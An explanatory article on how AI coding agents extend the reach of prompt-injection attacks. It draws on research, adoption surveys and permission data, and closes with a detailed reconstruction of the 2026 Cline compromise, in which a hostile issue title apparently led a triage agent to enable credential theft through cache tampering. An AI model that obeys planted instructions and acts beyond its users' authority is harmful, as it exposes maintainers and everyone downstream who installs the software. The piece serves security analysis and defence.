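# How the spread of AI agents extends the reach of prompt-injection attacks

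## What prompt injection is and what determines its reach

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model, in which someone writes text that makes the model follow their instructions instead of those of the person it works for. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. In the indirect form, the one that matters for AI agents, the attacker plants it in a web page, a bug report or a software package, and the model reads it while doing a task for someone else. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes several steps toward a goal with limited human direction. Planted text may make a chatbot give a wrong answer, but it may make an agent use its tools to run a program or send a file to a stranger.

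Planted text takes effect only when a model reads it. The harm it can do depends on how many agents read it and what their owners let them do. Most professional developers now use coding agents daily, and these agents read a lot of outside material and have broad permissions.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent reads and writes code and can usually run commands, on a developer's machine or on a build server (a computer that assembles and tests software automatically). *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes three generations of these assistants. From 2020, they completed the code a programmer was typing. From 2022, chat assistants wrote code on request, which the programmer then had to put in place. Since 2024, assistants have been able to open files, run commands and browse the web themselves. Programmers mostly no longer transfer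 the model's output to the machine themselves, so whatever checking they did at that step is mostly gone too.

Anthropic's guide *How Claude Code works* describes a typical request to an AI agent, in which a user asks it to fix some failing tests. The model can only produce text, so it writes a request to run the tests. The program around the model, which Anthropic calls the harness, runs them and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the error message, asks for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. Each result shapes the next step, and one task may involve dozens of steps. Users don't need to specify which files to read or which commands to run, according to the guide. The model therefore often reads text that its user has never seen.

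The agent also acts with its user's powers. According to the guide, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." On a developer's machine, the agent can often use credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder publish software or log in to a company's servers. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes the agent as inheriting the developer's privileges.

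A permission setting determines what checks a model's request must pass before it runs on the machine. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command. In auto mode, the default in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. This is a form of auto-approval, which lets an agent act without asking its user to confirm each step. The classifier may well catch more risky actions than a user who is tired of approving requests, but with no person confirming each step, an attacker often has to get past only software.

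### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The model works from a single context window, which holds the user's request, the maker's standing instructions, the contents of files and the output of commands. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection, in which a careless website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of that input as a command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never executes the input. A language model has no separate slot for input. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far.

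Developers do label the parts of that text, using tags to separate the user's words from tool output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these labels register inside the model. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then gave the model text that sounded like a user but was tagged as tool output. On one model, the way the text sounded outweighed its tag, and the probe gave an 88% chance that it was user text and a 9% chance that it was tool output.

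This carried over to behaviour: across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe found the least confusion and 70% where it found the most. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so those percentages shouldn't be applied to current models, but the explanation is more durable. A model can refuse an attack because the attack resembles ones from training, or because the model registers that the words came from a web page and carry no authority. Only the second kind of refusal extends to new wording, and Ye and colleagues think that current defences rely mostly on the first.

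Could better training close the gap? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that it cannot close it completely. They consider an ideal detector that looks at the model's internal representation of a piece of text and judges whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the detector's lowest possible error rate is

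error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It equals 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. Any overlap at all leaves some error. At the model's input the overlap is certain, because a word like "write" becomes the same string of numbers whether it stands in an order or in a document. For the later stages of processing, where the model has taken context into account, the paper assumes an overlap and does not prove it. And the error could be tiny. So the theorem denies anyone a guarantee, which is a good deal less than showing that models must often fail. It also exempts systems in which something outside the model decides which actions may go ahead.

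Separating instructions from data would not stop every attack either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an agent that never followed a foreign instruction could still act on false data, for instance by passing a poisoned value to one of its tools. David C concludes that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and ask what would happen if an attacker controlled the agent's tools directly.

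### History: from Willison (2022) to Greshake and colleagues (2023)

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a passage, would follow an instruction inside the passage instead. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection". In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) compared it to database attacks and hoped for a similar fix, with separate inputs for instructions and data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) concluded that he had no solution. By April 2023, he had added a note to the original post calling separate inputs "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the models then available.

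In these early cases the attacker addressed the model directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could instead plant instructions in material the model was likely to retrieve. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built themselves. They named code repositories as one possible hiding place, and described injections that could spread like a computer worm from one email assistant to the next. They also wrote that such attacks could affect millions of users. That figure reflected how widely companies were deploying such applications. No one had counted any victims, and the demonstrations showed only that particular applications would obey planted instructions.

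### Four quantities that make up reach

The reach of a planted text is the number of agents, machines or accounts it can affect, directly or through whatever its first victim distributes. It depends on how many agents fetch the resource that contains the text, how many of them read the hostile part, how many obey it, and what each of those has permission to do. The first three combine by multiplication:

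agents affected = agents that fetch × share that read × share that obey

Suppose 100,000 agents fetch a package, one in ten opens the file with the planted text, and one in a hundred of those obeys it. The attacker then controls 100 agents, and what the attacker can do with them depends on their permissions. Willison has quoted Anthropic's advice to run Claude Code without approval prompts only inside a container (a sealed-off environment) with no internet access. An attacker gains little from controlling an agent in such a container. An agent that holds the key to a popular package can be used to plant text in that package too, which repeats the attack on everyone who installs it.

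The formula is a simplification, because thousands of agents may run the same model and are likely to react similarly to the same text. An average obedience rate of 1% could mean that every text works on one agent in a hundred or, far more dangerously, that one text in a hundred works on nearly all of them.

A published figure may also cover only one part of reach. *CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, reports a "blast radius", the share of separate developers' agents that one attacker compromised. The averages ranged from 84.7% to 98.7% across three models. But each trial had ten agents, the experimenters exposed every agent to an attack, and the models are no longer the newest. The figures measure how often agents obeyed an attack under conditions that favoured the attacker, not how many agents would encounter one in ordinary use.

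Other evidence needs the same care. Developer surveys and download counts help estimate how many agents fetch a resource. Searches of GitHub and the web show how much hostile text agents might read. Tests of current models measure how readily they obey that text, and real incidents show most about agents' permissions.

### Registries, updates and supply-chain attacks before agents

Programmers write only part of the code they ship. The rest comes in packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other people maintain. Each project lists the packages it needs, and a program called a package manager downloads them from a registry, along with any other packages they need. A registry is a public catalogue, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The project's list may name an exact version of a package or accept a range. With a range, a later installation can pick up a newer release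 without anyone choosing it.

Coding agents now do some of this selecting. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes agents that choose packages and add them to the list on their own, often in outdated versions. It proposes a tool that makes the agent use the latest release, because old releases contain known flaws. This is sensible, but new corruptions also appear first in the latest release.

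Agents have their own catalogues of skills and plugins. A skill is a downloadable set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. A plugin adds tools or other functions to the agent. Plugin marketplaces try to tie each plugin to a reviewed version. Skills pose an awkward security problem because agents are supposed to follow their text, so an attacker who publishes one does not have to trick the agent into treating data as instructions.

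A supply-chain attack corrupts something that people download from a source they trust. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) measured how exposed the npm package registry was to such attacks, using data up to 2018. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people with the right to publish new versions. The most popular packages influenced more than 100,000 others. The registry had no systematic vetting, and a package ran with all the privileges of the application that used it.

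The event-stream case of 2018 shows how such an attack worked. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), an attacker talked their way into maintaining a popular package and added a malicious component on September 9. npm's security team learned of it on November 26. *The event-stream vulnerability*, from the open-source software foundation CNCF, reports that the package had over 1.5 million downloads a week and estimates that 12 million downloads contained the malicious code. The code was active only in the build of Copay, one company's Bitcoin wallet, where it targeted accounts with large balances, so most of those 12 million downloads harmed no one.

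Attackers narrowed their targets in the SolarWinds case too. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that nearly 18,000 customers received a corrupted update to the company's network software. The attackers then targeted a smaller group of valuable customers, including the federal government.

The hard part for an attacker is getting a package that many people install. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious packages that attackers published under names of their own from August 2023 onward, which were downloaded 40,000 times in three years. In August 2026, the attackers behind ChainDrop instead took over the account of one maintainer of established packages. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion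 Monthly Installs*, reports that the malicious code stole credentials and used them to spread to more than 430 packages; TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* puts the count above 1,300. Two billion is the packages' normal monthly traffic, and the number of people who installed a poisoned version must be far smaller. Still, one stolen account gave the attackers a route to all of that traffic, and the attack as reported involved no prompt injection.

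### Two routes to scale

Prompt injection can reach many machines in two ways. In the first, many users' agents read the same hostile text, for example in a popular skill or on a popular web page. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites work showing that a single malicious entry in a shared registry can reach every agent set up to install community skills automatically. The attack still works only on agents that read the text and obey it. If the share of agents that obey falls from 10% to 1%, the attack has 90% fewer victims.

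In the other, the attacker needs only one agent, if that agent works for the maintainer of popular software. The agent gives up a credential or alters a release, and the malicious code then spreads through ordinary software distribution. The compromise of the coding tool Cline in February 2026 was an attack of this kind. The people who install the corrupted release need not use AI agents themselves. Zimmermann and colleagues had already defined a measure of how far such an attack could spread, "maintainer reach", which counts all the packages that depend on anything a given maintainer publishes. They found that a very small number of maintainer accounts would be enough to put malicious code into most of npm.

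Low obedience rates give much less protection on this second route, because the attacker can try again. If an agent obeys one attempt in a hundred and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a maintainer might notice a hundred strange bug reports. But some projects run a triage agent, whose job is to read, sort and label whatever reports strangers send. David C relays a rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. An agent that follows this rule can still be tricked into mislabeling a report, but one that breaks it by having access to the project's publishing credentials gives any stranger who can file a report a chance to attack everyone who installs the software.

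## How many developers use coding agents

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* reports on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Nine in ten used a coding agent at work at least once a week, and 68% used one every day. Text that attackers plant in public places could therefore reach a very large number of agents.

### The JetBrains survey

JetBrains, which makes programming software, offered the tenth edition of its Developer Ecosystem Survey in eight languages. It set a quota for each region in proportion to its own estimate of the number of developers there, then reweighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products. The last adjustment matters because people who know a company's tools are more likely to answer its survey.

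Developers chose whether to answer the JetBrains survey, and weighting can't correct for traits that JetBrains did not measure, such as a taste for new tools. A random sample of 15,000 would probably put the 90% figure within half a percentage point of the truth, but the error here could be larger. JetBrains also sells its own coding agents and builds other companies' agents into its editors, so it gains if agents seem standard. There is no sign that it favored its own products, whose share was 9%, down from 11% in January. That makes the comparison between brands more credible but is little help in judging the 90% figure.

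JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* is the source of the January figures. The table gives the share of professional developers who used each tool at work.

| Tool | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| Antigravity (Google) | 6% | 6% |

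JetBrains took the January numbers from a separate survey of just over 10,000 developers. It recruited them mainly through Instagram advertisements that did not mention AI. The change of method might account for a few points either way, and perhaps for some of Cursor's decline, but it can hardly explain why Claude Code's share doubled in half a year.

The January report also found that 90% of developers regularly used some AI tool at work. This figure is easy to confuse with the newer one, but it includes users of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Only 74% had adopted a tool made specifically for developers, including people who used simple code completion. So at most about 74% used agents in January, and the share has risen a good deal since.

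Use is also becoming more concentrated. Claude Code is now the tool that 31% of developers use most, and 47% of US developers use it at work. This helps attackers because text that works against one agent tends to work against others that run the same model.

### Weekly users reported by OpenAI

Surveys can show what share of developers use coding agents, but only companies can give the total number of users. OpenAI has published the most figures. Codex had 1.6 million users in early March, according to Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026), and more than 5 million a week by June 2, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By mid-October the figure was more than 40 million, according to *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

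Most of that last jump reflects a change in what OpenAI counts. In July the company launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for general office tasks, and began publishing a single user count for it and Codex. That count had passed 10 million by July 21, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). The same month, 字母榜 complained in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) that OpenAI neither split the count by product nor defined an active user. 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports that in August the head of Codex announced 20 million users for Codex alone, while internal data obtained by CNBC showed about 20 million for OpenAI's coding and office agents together. OpenAI was also resetting usage limits at each milestone, which gave people a reason to run more tasks.

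The 40 million figure is therefore not an estimate of the number of developers. The June figure is the most recent one for Codex alone, and OpenAI said then that about 20% of Codex users were "knowledge workers", who wanted reports, spreadsheets and research. Excluding them leaves roughly 4 million people, most of them presumably developers.

Office workers who use Codex also belong in a count of people exposed to prompt injection. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* reports that Codex can connect to a user's email, calendar, documents and workplace chat. Strangers can send text to several of those. There can also be more agents than users, since more than 60% of Codex users were running several tasks at the same time at some point in the day, up from less than half in mid-April.

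Claude Code, the most widely used agent in the JetBrains survey, has no comparable total. Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing does not include the number of the tool's active users, according to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, which tracks the public activity of 30 coding agents. Anthropic has published that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That is half a working week during which the agent could encounter hostile text.

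### Downloads

Many agents are packages on npm, which publishes download counts. In November 2026, Amplifying recorded 10.9 million weekly downloads of Codex, 8.2 million of Claude Code, and 1.5 million each of GitHub Copilot's command-line version and the open-source agent OpenCode. All the command-line agents Amplifying tracks had a combined 24.8 million weekly downloads at the start of December, according to its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026).

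The 24.8 million downloads are requests for packages, and one developer can make many of them. A developer with two computers makes two requests, and each update adds another. A build server that starts from a clean machine for every test run may download the same agent hundreds of times a day. The total also misses some installations, because Anthropic now recommends installing Claude Code through other channels, which npm doesn't count. Amplifying describes its figures as a measure of install demand, "not an active-user count".

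Download counts are a poor measure of how many developers use each of the two leading agents. Codex has a third more npm downloads than Claude Code, but Claude Code had more than twice as many users in the JetBrains survey.

Download counts are more useful for estimating how far a corrupted release of an agent would spread. At 8.2 million downloads a week, a bad version that stayed up for one day could be downloaded over a million times, if every request fetched the newest release. Some of those downloads would go to unattended build servers. The number of separate machines would be smaller, but npm's count does not show by how much.

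### Traces in public code

Researchers can also look for traces of agents in published code. Programmers save their work in units called commits and propose changes to a shared project through pull requests. Many agents sign the commits they help with, and some open pull requests from their own accounts. Developers also add files to a project with instructions for agents on how the code works and which commands to run.

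In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for such traces. They estimated that 22% to 29% of projects had used a coding agent as of February 21, 2026. Four months earlier, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a paper on the same detection method, had put the share at 15% to 19%.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues found a much higher rate in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026). They examined 12,794 projects started after August 29, 2025, and between 72% and 76% showed agent use. When they reran the same analysis on older projects, the rate was 26% to 33%.

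The two ends of that range come from a simple correction. Of the new projects, 7,680 had agent files or a setting that hides such files. Another 1,510 had none but did have commits or pull requests marked by an agent. Together they make up 72% of the sample, which is the lower estimate. But marks on commits are easy to miss. Among the 7,680 projects with signs of agent files, only 73% also had marked commits. If the same detection rate holds for projects without files, the 1,510 stand for a larger number:

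1,510 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 2,060

Adding 2,060 to 7,680 gives 9,740, or 76%. The true figure could be higher, because a developer who keeps no agent files and also turns off signatures may be less typical than the correction assumes. Claude Code, for example, has a setting that removes its signature from commits.

There are also reasons to think these projects use agents more than most new software does. Each had at least 10 stars (bookmarks from other users), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. Many were tools for AI agents, and people who build such tools are among the most likely to use agents. A project counts as an adopter even if only one contributor used an agent once, although many projects used agents much more than that. Among new projects with agent files, 41% had agent marks on more than a fifth of their commits, about twice the share among older projects.

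The guidance files also matter for security because the software around the model loads many of them automatically. Every contributor's agent may therefore read the same file at the start of each session, so an attacker who changes that file does not have to rely on an agent happening to find it.

Amplifying counted 18,800 new public pull requests a week carrying Claude Code's mark in December 2025 and 1.9 million a week in late November 2026, part of a broader surge in activity on GitHub. Of the 1,990 most recent pull requests in Amplifying's December sample, 17.8% carried a mark from Claude Code or another agent. The share was 22.2% in a sample of 3,652 from the November data and 30.1% in an October count limited to 32 programming languages.

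These percentages are rough. Amplifying warns that its larger counts can vary by 30% to 40% between runs. Its weekly count for Jules, Google's agent, fell from 17,194 pull requests in the November data to 9 in the December edition, which looks much more like a measurement error than users leaving. The counts also exclude private code, where companies do most of their work, and Codex leaves no public mark when it runs from a developer's own command line.

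The survey finding that 90% of developers use agents weekly is compatible with only about a fifth of public pull requests carrying an agent's signature. Developers who use an agent every week may still write most changes without it or may have turned the signature off, and many pull requests come from students, hobbyists and automated updaters. The survey is the better guide to how many agents might read a hostile text, since an agent can read a poisoned file without contributing any public code.

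### How much authority users give their agents

An agent that asks before each command gives its user a chance to notice an attack, but many users turn off these requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Claude Code still asked by default at the time, so these users had chosen auto-approval.

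Anthropic describes this as a gradual build-up of trust, but the curve may also partly reflect who keeps using the tool. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who use the agent that often may have trusted it more from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) against 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users no longer approving every step, and instead watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to catch ordinary mistakes but a weak defence against prompt injection, because a command that sends a password to a stranger can finish in a second. The common reasons Anthropic lists for interrupting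 are mundane: the agent lacked some technical context, it was slow, or the user had changed their mind about the task. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives newer figures. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about 62% of users had at some point either done this or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. One click puts a user in the 62%, so the share of sessions is a better measure of everyday practice. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. For 5% the rule covered every command, and another 43% had exempted whole programming languages.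 Anthropic considers exempting a language essentially equivalent to exempting every command, since a program can do almost anything a command can.

People who keep the permission prompts approve 97% of them. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove inattention. To test for it, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier behind auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands.

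The testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at risk, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also published the result to justify a product change it wanted to make. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for either point to explain.

If the experiment is roughly right, the prompts were stopping few dangerous commands, so the share of users who turn them off matters less than it seems. The bigger change came on August 14, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The classifier should stop many attacks that a tired user would approve. But all those users now depend on the same classifier, so wording that gets past it once will probably get past it on many machines.

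Less is known about agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. In a sample of nearly a million actions by such agents, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Claude made these judgments about single actions, without seeing the rest of the task. They suggest that most deployments have some protection, but an attacker can steal credentials in very few actions.

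After an agent finishes, someone can check its code once more before merging it into the project. Amplifying looked at 268 merged pull requests by agents, in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. In 56% of them, nobody but the author had left a review. People reviewed 80.5% of GitHub Copilot's merged pull requests and 28.6% of Codex's. The sample is small, and an author may have read the code carefully without leaving any record. If a package is popular, though, a second reader may be the last person who could stop a malicious change before it reaches everyone who installs the package.

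### What nobody has counted

The counts overlap by an unknown amount. The shares that JetBrains reports for seven tools, including its own, add up to 110%, so some developers must use more than one. Adding company totals together would count those developers more than once. Amplifying found a similar overlap in code, where 13 of 92 sampled commits that credited the agent Cline also credited Claude or Copilot. A developer who runs two agents on the same project adds only one person to the total but gives an attacker two different models to target with planted text. Agents also work on each other's code. Of 519 automatic fixes that the review agent CodeRabbit proposed, at least 81 followed changes that credited another agent.

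Some agents hardly appear in these figures. Amplifying's ranking leaves out OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose users download skills from the fast-growing ClawHub registry. A survey of professional programmers would also miss many OpenClaw users, since they are not necessarily developers.

The lack of data on isolation is a more serious gap. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a built-in sandbox that confines the agent's tools to prevent dangerous actions. It calls this approach safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability. Anthropic doesn't say how many people use the sandbox, so it is hard to judge the risk in the quarter of sessions that start with checks switched off. Switching them off is reasonable if most of those sessions run in sealed containers with nothing worth stealing, but if most run on laptops that hold publishing keys, attackers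 have millions of hours of unguarded work to target.

A mass attack depends most on how many agents fetch the same package, page or skill on a given day. Download counts do not measure this, because an agent that runs npm's install command leaves much the same record as a developer who types it or a build server that repeats it every hour. An agent also may not read what it fetches, since installing a package can put thousands of files on a machine and the model may open none of them. JetBrains counts people, npm counts requests and Amplifying counts contributions, and none of these can be converted into the number of agents that read a particular file.

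## The Cline compromise of February 2026

Nobody knows how many agents read a given file, but an attack can spread widely even if only one agent reads the planted text. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, and it had about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. The attacker had probably obtained the publishing credential by planting text in the title of a bug report that an agent working for Cline's maintainers read.

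Cline comes as an extension for code editors and as a command-line program, and the attack affected only the command-line program. The company, also called Cline, had announced more than five million installations across editors. The command-line program, which the company distributes through npm, had around 90,000 downloads a week, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

### A triage agent that anyone could start

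On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a triage agent to the project's GitHub repository. Whenever someone opened an issue (a bug report or a request), GitHub's automation service started Claude Code to analyse the issue and respond. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue and so start the agent. The maintainers had allowed the agent to run commands on the machine that GitHub supplied for the job.

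The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the problem within days. Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that the automation copied the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt, so a title could include an instruction to download and run a stranger's program. Khan tested this on a copy of the project with the same model the maintainers were using, Claude Opus 4.5, and the agent complied every time. Opus 4.5 was a leading model at the time, though newer models have since replaced it and may be harder to fool.

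### Why a job with few privileges could endanger the releases

On paper, the triage agent had little power. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), it could read the project's code and edit issues, but it could not change the code and had no publishing credentials. David C's rule is that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, and a maintainer who checked the agent's permissions against that rule might well have been satisfied.

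An attacker could get around those limits through a shared cache. Building a program involves downloading the packages it depends on, and GitHub lets a project cache them so that later jobs can skip the download. All jobs that run on the project's main line of code share this cache, even if they don't need it. One of those jobs, which published a test version of Cline every night, loaded packages from the cache and had the publishing credentials. Someone who controlled the triage job could therefore leave altered files in the cache and wait for the nightly job to run them.

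The credentials used to publish test versions could also publish the finished product. The two main stores for editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, issue credentials that cover everything a publisher offers. npm can limit a credential to one package, but Cline published its test and finished versions under the same package name.

Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that none of these weaknesses was new. Khan had published software that automates the cache tampering. The triage agent gave strangers a way to start the attack chain.

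### From the first report to the unauthorized release

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to one of Cline's developers a week later, sent its chief executive a message on January 18 and emailed the company again on February 7. He received only a ticket number in reply. On February 9, he published his findings, and within about half an hour Cline had removed the triage agent and begun replacing its credentials.

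The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. He passed this on to Cline, which answered on February 11 that it had replaced every publishing credential, checked all releases since December 21, and found no unauthorized ones.

Cline was wrong about the npm credential because someone at the company had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline had checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed no active ones, but that page did not list the exposed token.

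At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0. It was identical to an earlier release except for one added step that installed OpenClaw, the agent whose users download skills from ClawHub. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and seven minutes later marked the bad one as deprecated, which warns people not to use it.

### 4,000 downloads and a low impact

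The download figure comes from StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm for suspicious releases, and appears in Likhith (2026), *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. It is close to Cline's normal traffic. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to February 17 in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (2026). Eight hours is a third of a day, so the expected number is

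418,545 ÷ 30 ÷ 3 ≈ 4,650

The attacker apparently did nothing to attract downloads and didn't need to.

The number of affected machines was probably well below 4,000, though nobody has published a count. One build server can download the same release many times, and security scanners download new releases to inspect them. The best independent sign that the release reached real machines is a vague one from Microsoft's security researchers, who saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day (The Hacker News, 2026). Many accounts still treat the downloads as compromised computers. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from the security company grith.ai, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes thousands of systems with a rogue copy of OpenClaw.

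Plate judged the impact low. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the release did not start the background service it runs through. Plate thought the attack looked more like a prank and told users they did not need to change their passwords.

Plate's reading fits the facts better than Likhith's. Likhith was more worried, because OpenClaw can run commands and read files, normally keeps running in the background and had a serious flaw in older versions. But the bad release fetched the latest version, and one commenter on LWN pointed out that OpenClaw does nothing until someone connects it to a language model.

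Cline's advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), carries a severity rating of "low". Michael Bargury, a security researcher who investigated the attack, disagreed in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), calling it as severe as a breach can be. The disagreement is mostly about whether to rate the damage the attack did or the damage it could have done. This release did little damage, but whoever published it could have put anything in the same installation step, including a program that steals credentials, as SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes.

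### How the attacker got the credential

Cline has confirmed that the triage agent was vulnerable and that someone used a stolen npm token to publish the release. The token was probably stolen through that vulnerability, but this is an inference.

Bargury found the most important evidence in GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity. On January 28, twelve days before Khan published, an account called "glthub-actions" opened an issue on Cline's real project with hostile text in its title. The second letter of the account name is a lowercase L, so at a glance it looks like GitHub's own automation. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". Over the next three days, it opened and closed several more issues.

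The text closely resembled Khan's. Khan had run his tests in a public copy of the project, where anyone could read them from January 2, and Bargury concludes that the attacker had been watching Khan's activity on GitHub. So this attacker did not get the idea from Khan's article. Copycats who read the article had very little time, because Cline removed the triage agent within half an hour and the theft depended on a nightly release.

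Khan himself next found that Cline's nightly release job had failed several times between January 31 and February 3, in a way typical of his own cache-tampering software. He wrote that the triage agent was the most obvious way in but that he could not be sure. The anonymous emailer, who wrote a week later, was right that the npm credential still worked.

This sequence is hard to explain unless someone stole the credential through the triage agent. But no public record shows the agent obeying the hostile issue or the credential leaving Cline's systems. Bargury could not recover the program the issue pointed to, because the account's owner had deleted it. Cline's postmortem describes how an attacker could have taken the credentials and then says only that "a third party" used one. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. The Hacker News and Snyk both present the theft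 through the triage agent as fact, which goes a little further than this evidence.

### Who was responsible

The person's identity is unknown. Khan says he tested only on his own copy of Cline's project, and Bargury is highly confident that "glthub-actions" belonged to someone else.

Bargury also attributes the February 17 release to that account, but the evidence for this is weaker. Bargury worked with a Claude-based research tool, and a draft in the published working notes, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), leaves open whether the account published the release or a third person did after obtaining the token. Bargury's final timeline does not settle the question, because it shows the release coming from Cline's own npm account, which anyone with the token could have used.

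Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. Just before targeting Cline, the same account had probed a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The harmless payload also fits this explanation. But bug hunters normally report flaws to the company, and this person installed unwanted software on strangers' computers. Commenters on LWN suggested that the attack was a joke or an attempt to inflate OpenClaw's installation numbers, and the evidence doesn't rule out either.

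### One obedient agent was enough

If the theft happened as it appears to have, only one agent had to follow the planted text, and it may have done so only once. npm delivered the altered version 2.3.0 like any other release, so the copies of Cline on users' machines did not need to read anything hostile. The result would have been the same if Cline had not been a coding agent.

If the agent had refused at first, the attacker could have kept opening issues. Once one attempt succeeded, the model's tendency to refuse no longer affected the number of downloads, which depended on how popular the package was and how long the release stayed online.

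StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release as suspicious 14 minutes after it appeared, but the release stayed available. If the 4,000 downloads came at an even rate, about 120 happened before the flag and the other 97% after it. StepSecurity sells a tool that by default makes projects wait two days before accepting a new package version, and a delay like that would have protected its users completely.

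The attack could also have been much larger. Cline replaced its credentials for the two extension stores, and its check found no unauthorized extension releases. But the sender of the anonymous email claimed to have the OpenVSX credential too. If so, for several days before February 9 someone may have been able to publish an unauthorized version of the extension. Editors can update extensions automatically, so such a release could have reached many more people than the command-line program did, and the attacker would not have needed to fool a second agent.

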